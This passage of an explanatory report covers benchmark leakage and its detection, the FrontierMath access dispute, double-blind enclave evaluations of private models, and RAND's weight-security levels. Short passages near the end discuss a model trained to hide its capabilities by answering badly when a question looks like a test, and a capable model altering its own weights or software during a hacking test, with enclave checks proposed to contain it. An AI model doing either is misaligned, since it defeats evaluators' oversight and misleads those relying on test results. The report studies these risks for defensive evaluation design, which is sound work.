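C is the computing power used in training, and R is the number of copies. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, while C₀ and α describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as computing power grows. E was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so by this measure, one leaked copy lowered the loss more than unlimited extra computing power would have. But this comparison indefinitely extends a curve fitted to small models, and the models that had seen one copy still scored no better on the test.

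Long answers are harder to reproduce from memory. A model that recalls each token with 99% probability will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the experiment, the researchers trained the largest model with 316 copies, then added randomness to its choice of words. Its accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% at 400 tokens. A leak is therefore likely to help most on tests with short answers, such as multiple-choice tests.

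#### Evidence from released models

Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* offers more direct evidence from four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after answering. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with any answer options and the correct answer. They also recalculated each model's average score on 20 tests, counting every leaked question as wrong.

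| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE, made by Baidu, fell from first place to last. The leaked questions the researchers found account for at most 16.6 points of its average. The real benefit is probably smaller, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of them anyway. Leaks that the method missed could have added more.

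*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) studied 47 released models and found that leaks raised most scores by similar amounts, so the rankings rarely changed. The researchers calibrated their method on 74 models that they had fine-tuned under known conditions, including some trained on leaked questions. They note that exceptions occur, and ERNIE may be one. The finding offers little reassurance to the owner of a private test, because a private test may leak to only one company and give it an advantage over the rest, whereas every developer can find a public one.

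### What detection can miss

Finding no matches doesn't show that the training data was clean. All four base models reproduced the opening text of 2–3.4% of the questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but none of these questions counted as leaked because the models didn't reproduce them in full. A model trained on a paraphrased copy might never produce an exact match. The method also needs a base model, which the developers of proprietary models rarely release.

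The method can also produce false positives. Each model appeared to leak 13–14% of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence can write the other without having trained on it, so the researchers don't count these matches as evidence of a leak.

Changing the questions is another way to look for memorization. When researchers altered 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are consistent with memorization, but the altered tasks may just be harder. Ruling that out would require testing a model that had definitely never seen the originals.

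Later training can also hide a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. Models previously trained on more than ten copies of the test became worse at predicting its solutions, because they were forgetting what they had memorized.

### ARC Prize's three levels of secrecy

The ARC Prize Foundation divides its reasoning tasks by who may see them. Anyone can download the public tasks, which developers use for practice. The foundation sends the semi-private tasks to commercial models, and only a few trusted parties can access the fully private ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the foundation's competition, the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. The report calls the private set "theoretically free from leakage".

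The private tasks are safer because contestants hand in their software and the foundation runs it on the tasks. A model offered only through an online service can't be tested this way, so the foundation uses the semi-private test for the best-known models. If an open model isn't available from its creator, the foundation uses another public host, which adds one more company that could leak the tasks.

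The foundation limits this exposure by testing only selected models. It also checks that submitted software doesn't log sensitive information or contact unknown services. Financial sponsors, which include AI companies, get no special access to the hidden tasks.

The foundation also compares public and semi-private scores to look for leaks. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, so a shrinking gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. On ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so a leak would widen the gap. Small leaks are hard to detect either way. On ARC-AGI-2, the foundation accepts a submission if the two scores are within three percentage points, and a leak of three of the 120 tasks would add at most 2.5 points to the semi-private score.

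### What other protections stop

| Protection | What it prevents or reveals | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve questions that no model has seen | Reveals a large gain from leaked questions | Small gains; each reserve question is exposed once used |
| Canary string | Helps developers remove copies from training data | Copies without the string; developers who don't filter |
| Encrypted file | Keeps out automatic web collection | Anyone with the password who republishes the text |
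| Gated download | Records who received the file | Sharing after download |
| Answers kept apart | Keeps the answer key from the developer | Developers who solve the questions themselves |
| Single-use questions | Stops a leak from affecting later tests | Leaks before or during the only test |
| Contract against logging | Makes storing prompts a breach | Accidents, intruders and violations that nobody detects |

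A canary string is a long random identifier that a dataset's creators put in every file. Developers can search their training text for it and remove any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on a copy. Unlike the planted passwords in Dragos's experiment, the string doesn't trigger an alert. Including it in prompts sent to a host would help an honest developer exclude the questions from training, but it would also help a dishonest one find them.

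GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, used a canary string and a password-protected file. The language model ERNIE still wrote out 34.6% of GPQA's main set with the answers. Either ERNIE's training text included copies without these protections, or nobody filtered out copies that still had them.

Detecting a modest leak takes many reserve questions. For example, if a model scores about 50% on a test with 250 questions its developer has seen and 50 the developer hasn't, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points between its scores on the two sets could easily be due to chance.

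Single-use questions are expensive. A LessWrong commenter cites Epoch AI job advertisements that offered $300 to $1,000 for each FrontierMath problem. At those rates, 300 new problems for each test would cost $90,000 to $300,000, not including the cost of checking them. Scores from different sets of questions are also harder to compare.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and news reports said it kept the problems unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. That day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

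In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could read both the problems and the solutions, except those in a planned reserve set. Epoch AI could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, but admitted that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

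Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Other participants urged him to get this in writing, which would at least have increased OpenAI's legal risk if it broke the agreement. One of the mathematicians wasn't sure a written agreement would be reassuring, and asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept to it. The agreement as Besiroglu described it didn't mention using the problems to compare versions of a model.

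OpenAI's staff described FrontierMath as "strongly held out". One of them, Nat McAleese, said on Twitter that the company hadn't used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. His claim is plausible, since OpenAI announced o3 only weeks after Epoch AI announced the test, but outsiders couldn't verify it. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its results accurately but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for them until it had tested the model on the reserve problems.

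Accounts of those reserve problems also conflicted. Besiroglu described a set that OpenAI hadn't seen, while Glazer said Epoch AI was still developing it. Epoch AI then stated that OpenAI would receive all 50 problems but not the solutions. Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this wouldn't test the model on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. He was right, but withholding the solutions still had some value because a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve.

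No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The undisclosed access caused the damage, because readers had assumed that o3 was scored on a test OpenAI couldn't see. Meyer (2025), in Fortune, quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus as saying that companies that aren't open about their access to test material shouldn't be taken seriously. A published score should therefore come with a statement of who owns the questions, who can read the questions and answers, and what those with access have agreed not to do with them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now discloses that OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to part of it.

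### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders can't correct questions they can't read. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version was released on 12 June, 19 months after Epoch AI announced the test. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. If all those errors had made the official answers wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored 58% on the original version.

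People who can't see a test's questions also depend on its creators' description of it. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that the most famous remarks about FrontierMath's difficulty applied only to its hardest quarter. People who had read those remarks could easily have overestimated the significance of o3's 25% score.

Public tests have errors too, but outsiders can find them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for scoring MATH accepted only about 70% of the test's own reference solutions. They could check this because the solutions and the program were both public, and they worked with the developers to fix the program. An evaluator can also publish the scoring software for a private test without revealing any questions.

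Publishing a small random sample of the questions would also help. If 42% of a test's problems contain errors, a random sample of 12 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one. Epoch AI has made 12 FrontierMath problems public, but readers can estimate the overall error rate from them only if Epoch chose them at random and didn't check them more carefully than the rest. Evaluators can publish the remaining questions once they retire the test, though corrections will then come too late for scores people have already relied on.

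Until then, the evaluator can ask outside specialists to check the questions under a confidentiality agreement. This would probably have caught many of FrontierMath's errors earlier, but each specialist would be another person who could leak the questions. If a specialist pasted a question into a hosted chatbot to check the answer, an AI company would receive the question in plaintext.

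## Can a private test be run on a private model?

An evaluator can test an open model in secret by downloading the weights and running the questions on its own machine. With a private model, the developer won't hand over the weights and the evaluator doesn't want to hand over the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, every earlier outside test of such a model required one side to risk exposing its weights or questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, open-source software that lets organizations run a joint computation on data they don't share. In 2024 and 2026 it took part in trials meant to keep both the weights and the questions private.

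### The ordinary arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to send the questions to the developer's API under a contract that forbids logging. The developer risks little, because the evaluator sees only answers and the developer can close the account at any time. The evaluator has to trust the developer's promise, its security and every intermediary on the route. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such contracts have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. All three authors work for Google, and an evaluator cannot check the claim.

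If the developer lends its weights to the evaluator, the evaluator can keep the questions on its own systems, but the developer has to trust the evaluator's staff and security for as long as the copy exists. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of frontier weights to protect a test. Some evaluators do get access to weights to study a model's inner workings, but they tend to have close ties to the developer or work as its employees.

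A developer could also lend the evaluator encrypted weights. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, a standard under which the weights stay encrypted until the borrower's machine passes attestation, and the lender can later withdraw access. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the standard's 91 public checks use synthetic attestation evidence and skip the GPU's cryptographic verification, so passing them shows only that the software's logic works. The model would also run in the evaluator's building or on a machine the evaluator rents, so the developer would have to worry about physical attacks on the enclave.

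The evaluator's staff can instead bring the questions to the developer's offices, watch the test and take the file home afterwards, but the questions still pass through the developer's machines in plaintext. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) says that outside access typically requires long legal agreements, a secure facility or tight limits on what researchers can ask.

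Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, so on-site access may become more common. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between developers and evaluators as lopsided, with no uniform rules to protect evaluators from pressure or conflicts of interest. An evaluator who needs the developer's invitation to return may hesitate to publish a bad score.

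### Why protection from the cloud operator isn't enough

An enclave normally protects one customer from the company that runs the machine. A private test puts two customers inside the same enclave, and memory encryption doesn't protect them from each other. The developer's program could send the questions out, and the evaluator's scoring program could copy the weights into its results file.

Trask and colleagues begin with a simpler case, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave running a short open-source program. The program accepts two balances, outputs the name of the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires can trust the program because they can read all of it, and both check the attestation report before sending their balances.

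A model test is harder because the programs contain secrets too. The developer's inference code reveals how the model is built, and the evaluator's code may reveal what the test looks for. If each side hides its code, neither can tell whether the other's program will leak its data.

The proposed solution is to let each side hide parts of its code but limit what the hidden parts can do. Most of a model's inference code calls functions from public libraries such as PyTorch, and the secret is how the developer combines them. The developer redacts the sensitive lines, and a program called syft-restrict confirms that they call only functions on an agreed list. The list can include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The evaluator learns that the hidden lines can't send the questions anywhere, without learning how the model works. The evaluator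 can redact its own code in the same way.

This restricts hidden code from sending data out by itself, but the test still has to release a result. Hidden code can influence that result, so the two sides also need to agree on what the result contains and who receives it.

### The double-blind procedure

Suppose an evaluator has 500 private chemistry questions and a developer has an unreleased model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, they would take these steps:

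1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares the questions and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave with PySyft installed. Whoever starts it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it from its own computer.
4. Each side can upload a mock version of its asset, such as a fake model that accepts real requests and returns invented answers. The other side uses it to write and debug code. If the model has a standard interface, they can skip this step.
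5. Each side uploads its real asset and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each side reads the other's visible code, checks the report on the redacted lines, and approves or refuses the computation.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they chose. They then shut the enclave down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Both sides upload their secrets before they approve each other's code, so they depend on PySyft to run nothing until both have agreed. They can check PySyft in advance because it is open source and the attestation report covers it.

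The developer can also refuse a test it dislikes, even if the procedure would protect the questions. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's earlier projects all gave the system's owner this power, and suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research.

The table compares what each side has to trust under these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator has to trust | What the developer has to trust |
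|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging contract | The developer's promise and security, and every intermediary | Very little |
| Readable weights on loan | That these are the weights the developer really uses | The evaluator's staff and security |
| Locked weights on loan | The same, and that the developer's software sends nothing back | The enclave, and whoever can physically reach it |
| Evaluator's staff on site | The developer's machines and staff | The visitors, with whatever they see |
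| Double-blind enclave | The hardware maker, the enclave's software and whoever controls the machine | The same |

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried an early version in 2024. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, they used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's private data.

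Each organization kept its asset and a mock copy on its own server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using AMD's SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock copies and submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use the real assets. Both organizations approved and signed the code, then sent their assets to the enclave over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who started the test received the results.

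According to Beers and Toner, the trial let Anthropic read the evaluation code and let the researcher see the model's full architecture. The procedure for redacting code came later.

With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. Beers and Toner say that running the evaluation took "under two hours", which is consistent with 71 seconds but much less precise. Neither figure shows how long a real test would take, because this one used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and only five rows of questions. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organization spent getting internal permission to take part.

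### The 2026 pilots

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced two pilots that used real private test data to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights Google doesn't release. A similar arrangement was already in use in medicine. IT Brief New Zealand reports that MedPerf, a platform from the benchmarking organization MLCommons, lets developers test medical models on private patient data in Confidential Space, the Google enclave service that the pilots also used.

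AVERI ran one of the Gemini tests. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes it as a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies. AVERI took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, an MLCommons safety test, and no model had processed them before. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Their writers had signed confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons hadn't shared the questions widely even among its own working groups.

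The enclave used Intel's TDX and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent the uncompressed weights into it, and Google's software ran the model there, communicating with the other programs through a channel internal to the machine. AVERI encrypted the questions beforehand and decrypted the answers afterwards, and its staff rated the answers. OpenMined says AVERI couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers.

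Trask and colleagues' diagram of the procedure shows only overall metrics leaving the enclave. In the AVERI test, the answers themselves must have left, since staff rated them. This gave AVERI more information about the model than a score would have, but it didn't undermine the secrecy of the questions, because AVERI already had them.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other test, using its own private prompts for eliciting content that would be harmful in Singapore. This test also used enclaves on Google Cloud. The published accounts give much less detail about it and don't identify who rated the answers.

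#### What the evaluators still had to take on trust

AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code. Trask and colleagues had hoped to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, so that syft-restrict could check the redacted parts, but they decided that replacing Google's proprietary functions would take too much engineering. Some of the code that handled the questions was therefore neither readable nor limited to the agreed list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

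Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare it with the attestation report. The operating system's source code is public and a third party validates how Google builds it, but each build includes a private signing key that outsiders don't have. Google's own services signed and verified the report.

Google was therefore the model's developer, the cloud operator and the verifier. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the hardware maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees, but the physical attacks published in 2025 suggest that the machine's owner might be able to break them alone. In the 2024 trial, the machine belonged to Microsoft, which owned neither the test nor the model. An evaluator who distrusts Google would be better protected if the 2026 test were repeated on another company's cloud, though Google would then have to trust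 that company with Gemini's weights.

The pilot still gives useful protection against the accidental leaks that a no-logging contract can't rule out. Getting the questions out of the enclave would probably take deliberate work, such as hiding an instruction in the uninspected code or attacking the hardware. Nobody has reported any sign that Google did either.

#### The missing results

Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the pilots' findings. That report doesn't include scores or the number of questions each evaluator used, and neither do the announcements from Google DeepMind and OpenMined. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust their results.

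The pilots were meant to test the procedure, so they could succeed without a published score. But readers can't tell how many questions the enclave handled, or whether Gemini answered them as safely as it does in ordinary use. The technical report also gives the performance loss from protection as less than 5%, a figure it takes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. It doesn't report a measurement from the pilots, and Wang and colleagues found a loss of 15–17% in tests on an H100.

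Secrecy doesn't explain the missing score. A pass rate and the number of questions would reveal almost nothing about either side's secrets.

### What the results can reveal

The amount of information that leaves the enclave depends on the form of the result. If the test has 500 questions, the total score can take 501 values, so it holds about nine bits. A list of passes and failures contains 500 bits. The full answers, at 300 tokens each from a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, can hold up to about 320 kilobytes in total.

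Even if the evaluator's code could reach the model's weights and hide pieces of them in the answers, copying a 9-gigabyte file would take about 28,000 such tests. The answers do show how the model behaves, as they would through an API, and someone could train an imitation on a large number of them.

Much more data can leave if the evaluator studies the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If a model has 60 layers that each produce 5,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number, each token yields 600 kilobytes. Saving the activations for all 150,000 tokens of the answers would produce 90 gigabytes, ten times the size of the weight file in the previous example. The developer would therefore have reason to limit the size of the output as well as read the code that creates it. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026)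 reports that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank working on tests of this kind, includes such controls in its design.

They add that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. The published details of the AVERI test give a clue to the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If the whole model was in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory and each weight took two bytes, it has fewer than 40 billion weights. At one byte each, the limit would be 80 billion.

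The developer can learn about the test too. The evaluator should withhold the model's answers from the developer, because some will restate the questions. A dishonest developer could also learn a little from the score. For example, it could upload a model trained to fail every question except those that mention a particular poison, and the score would show roughly how many questions mention it. Repeating this with other words would gradually reveal the test's subjects. The two sides should therefore agree on the number of runs, and the evaluator should require the same weights each time.

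### Is the tested model the one customers use?

McCann-Sayles and Verma say that attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights. The enclave can hash the weights to show which file it loaded, but the evaluator needs other evidence that customers get the same file. A developer could submit a cautious version for a safety test and sell a different one. The service may also include filters outside the model, which a test of the weights alone would miss.

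FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, could help link a private test to the public service. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to specific weights without revealing them. The developer can later prove that those weights produced a particular reply. If the enclave checked the weights against the same commitment, a proof for a reply from the public service would show that the tested weights produced it. Nobody is reported to have combined FlashProve with an enclave in this way.

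According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prototype handled Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. It used about 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary serving. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the computing needed, which might be acceptable. The developer has to process the prompt to make the proof, so an evaluator should use retired questions for these checks.

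Testing the right weights can still mislead if the developer has trained the model to hide what it can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this a very difficult open problem. An enclave keeps the developer from seeing the questions, but the model can still deliberately answer badly when a question looks like a test.

### What larger models would need

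The single GPU used in the pilots is too small for the largest models. GLM-5.1, an open model, has about 744 billion weights. At one byte each, they would need more than nine times that GPU's memory, so the enclave has to span several GPUs.

Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that GPU protection didn't yet support work spread over several GPUs. *Attestable Audits* noted the same problem in June 2025 and used Amazon's Nitro enclaves, without protected GPUs, for its prototype of a verifiable safety test. By June 2026, Pour Demain had run GLM-5.1 in a protected machine with eight H200 GPUs.

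Pour Demain also collected activations, using vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's institute. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. The double-blind pilots tested only answers, so Pour Demain's work shows a further use for enclaves.

| Way of running the model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Added by protection |
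|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| Separate commands to the GPU | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| Separate commands, with vllm-lens | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

For GLM-5.1, protection added about 7% to the time for ordinary generation and 33% to the time with vllm-lens. The tool can't copy activations while the GPU replays a recorded sequence of commands, so the processor has to send each command separately over the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma emphasize the 33–38% slowdown from protection, but their table shows that an evaluator would wait almost five times as long for a protected run with vllm-lens as for ordinary unprotected generation, mainly because of the separate commands. They suggest sending commands separately only for the layers under study. Both write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform,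 so they have an interest in showing that the method is practical.

Trask and colleagues plan to let evaluators write code for a model without seeing its architecture. They also plan to extend their method to clusters with encrypted connections, since models with trillions of weights may need several machines. After the 2024 trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal proprietary details. Encrypting the messages doesn't remove those timing patterns.

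Better hardware could reduce how much both sides must trust the machine's owner. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing AI chips in tamper-proof cases, each with a small processor that can sign statements about the chip's work. An attempt to open the case would erase the signing key. This remains a proposal, and they expect early versions may have to compromise on security.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain a very capable model during a hacking test. They suggest that if the model changed its own weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Ordinary attestation wouldn't detect such a change, because it measures the software only at startup. The enclave would have to keep checking its own software during the test, using a checker that the model couldn't alter.

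For now, Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost. Participants in the 2024 trial asked for something like a browser's lock icon, which shows that a connection is secure so people don't have to read the certificates. Such an icon could replace much of the work of checking measurements, but someone would still have to review the evaluation code and decide which results may leave the enclave.

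## How are model weights guarded against copying?

The enclave in Google's pilot protected one copy of Gemini's weights during one test. A developer also has to protect every other copy, because a thief needs only one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights, including finding an extra copy with weaker security. Citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND adds that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

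### How one model becomes many copies

Suppose a developer trains a model and keeps ten checkpoints from training. It also makes a compressed version that is cheaper to run, stores both the full and compressed versions in four regions, and backs up each version once. That makes 20 files. If 100 machines run the model, each with one copy on disk and another in GPU memory, there are 220 copies in total.

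| Copy | Why it exists | Who or what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Recovering from a crash, comparing versions | Training engineers and every program that can read the training storage |
| Converted version | Cheaper or faster serving | The engineers and software that convert it |
| Regional copy | Faster downloads, and a spare if one region fails | Storage administrators in that region, perhaps at another company |
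| Research copy | Fine-tuning and experiments | Researchers and whoever runs their server |
| Local disk cache | Quick restarts | The machine's administrators, and anyone who later gets the disk if it isn't encrypted |
| GPU memory | Answering requests | The serving program and, without an enclave, the machine's administrators |

If each of the 220 copies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one was stolen. In practice the risks aren't independent, because the 100 serving machines probably share administrators and software. One stolen password could expose them all, so running 50 machines instead wouldn't help much. Deleting a forgotten copy on a researcher's server might help more, because that server has its own users and security mistakes.

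### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and skill. It then defined a security level (SL) for each group. A company at a given level should be able to stop that group and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the protections it adds for weights |
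|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access control, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storage on servers only, managed keys, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A few central storage locations, restricted interfaces, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Enclaves, hardware limits on outbound data |
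| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND places states at two levels because it separates standard operations, which the leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, from the few they give top priority.

Protection against insiders begins only at SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, so a single employee can still steal the weights from a developer that has strong passwords, encrypted disks and up-to-date software.

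The levels are based on expert judgement, because most thefts by states never become public. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

#### The 2026 version of Level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) expanded the third level into 262 controls against 31 highly feasible kinds of attack. RAND adapted the controls from a general catalogue published by NIST, the US standards institute. RAND expects that a company could introduce them in stages within 6 to 12 months.

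A company with none of the controls in place would have to complete five to ten a week. Few companies would start from there, but the schedule is still RAND's design goal, not a record of how long the work has taken anyone. The measures that most directly concern copies were already part of Level 3 in 2024.

### Keeping track of copies

A developer can't protect a copy it doesn't know about. RAND's broader guide to AI security recommends a central inventory of the models in production. The inventory should also include checkpoints and research copies, which may never reach production.

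At SL2, a developer either blocks unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. A search program can compare each file's hash with those of known weight files, but this misses converted copies, so the program should also look for very large files and common weight formats. SL3 reduces the need for searching by keeping weights in a few central locations and preventing researchers from making their own copies. It also bars weights and their keys from machines the developer shares with other organizations, which rules out much ordinary cloud hosting.

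The same rules cover transfers and caches. A developer at SL2 doesn't send readable weights over a public or unencrypted connection. It encrypts every stored copy, including those on serving machines' local disks, and should delete a machine's local copy when that machine stops running the model.

RAND's guide lists regular backups among its protections against model theft. Backups help a developer recover from damage or deletion, but they don't prevent theft, and each one is another copy to guard.

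### Keys and approvals

RAND's SL2 calls for 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a separate management system. A hardware security module can hold the keys more securely, but it is too slow to decrypt a terabyte of weights. Developers can therefore use two layers of keys. An ordinary processor encrypts the weights with a data key, and the module encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the module. To load the model, a machine sends the module only the short data key to decrypt. A key service can also withhold keys from any machine that fails attestation, as in the NIST prototype.

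Two-person approval protects against a single dishonest employee or a single stolen login. RAND's Level 3 includes it among the rules for sensitive access. For example, an engineer who wants to copy a model to a new region submits the file's name, its destination and a reason, and a colleague reviews the request. The storage system starts the transfer only after both confirm it with their own security keys. The approval gives little protection if an administrator can bypass that system and read the disk directly. It also fails if the two people collude or the reviewer approves everything by habit.

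Serving machines restart too often for people to approve every load. Attestation suits those routine loads better, while human approval suits unusual transfers.

### Encrypted files that serving software can load

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to Safetensors, a widely used file format for weights. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists every tensor (a block of weights) and its position in the file. Serving programs use the header to load only the tensors they need. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor with its own random key. The header stores these keys, encrypted with a master key.

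When a serving program opens the file, it checks a signature that reveals any change to the header. It then sends the header and information about its machine, such as an attestation report, to a key service. If the machine meets the conditions written in the header, the service returns the master key. The program decrypts each tensor when it first needs it.

For a model with 32 billion weights, the encrypted file is only about 178 kilobytes larger, but it takes much longer to load. The table shows load times in vLLM, the serving program described earlier.

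| Model | Ordinary file | Encrypted file | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 6 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 seconds | 27 seconds | 16 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1 seconds | 62 seconds | 20 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 seconds | 112 seconds | 15 times |

Zhu and colleagues describe the average slowdown in loading as roughly eightfold, but their measurements for six models average about thirteenfold. Once loaded, the models generated text within 3% of their normal speed, so the delay matters mainly to a host that often starts new machines. At the largest model's loading rate, a one-terabyte file would take almost half an hour to load.

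A better program could probably reduce this delay, because decryption took only 13.5% of the time needed to load one large tensor. Nearly all the rest was spent copying data and passing it to Python. The comparison may also exaggerate the slowdown, because the ordinary 32-billion-weight file was probably already in main memory. It loaded at more than 8 gigabytes a second, much faster than the test machine's hard drive could supply it. Decryption accounts for a smaller share of the total time when a machine has to read the file from a slow disk.

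CryptoTensors protects copies in storage, in transit and in disk caches, but not a running model, because the decrypted tensors stay in memory. The master key also leaves the key service, so an intruder who finds it on a serving machine can decrypt any copy of the encrypted file. Zhu and colleagues assume that attackers don't have the keys, and an enclave would help to justify that assumption.

The file can also contain conditions for the loading program itself to check. Someone who has the master key could remove those checks from the program, so a developer should rely on the conditions the key service enforces.

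### Using the weights without reading them

Encryption doesn't stop someone with permission to read the decrypted weights from copying them. At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody, including authorized staff, have direct read access, and that people use the weights only through software the security team has reviewed.

For a public service, the software could accept text and return only the model's output. Researchers who train the model need more access, so RAND suggests giving them two functions. One would run inputs through the model and return the final layer's results. The other would accept corrections for that layer and return the corresponding corrections for the inputs. With these functions, researchers could run many training experiments without seeing the weights.

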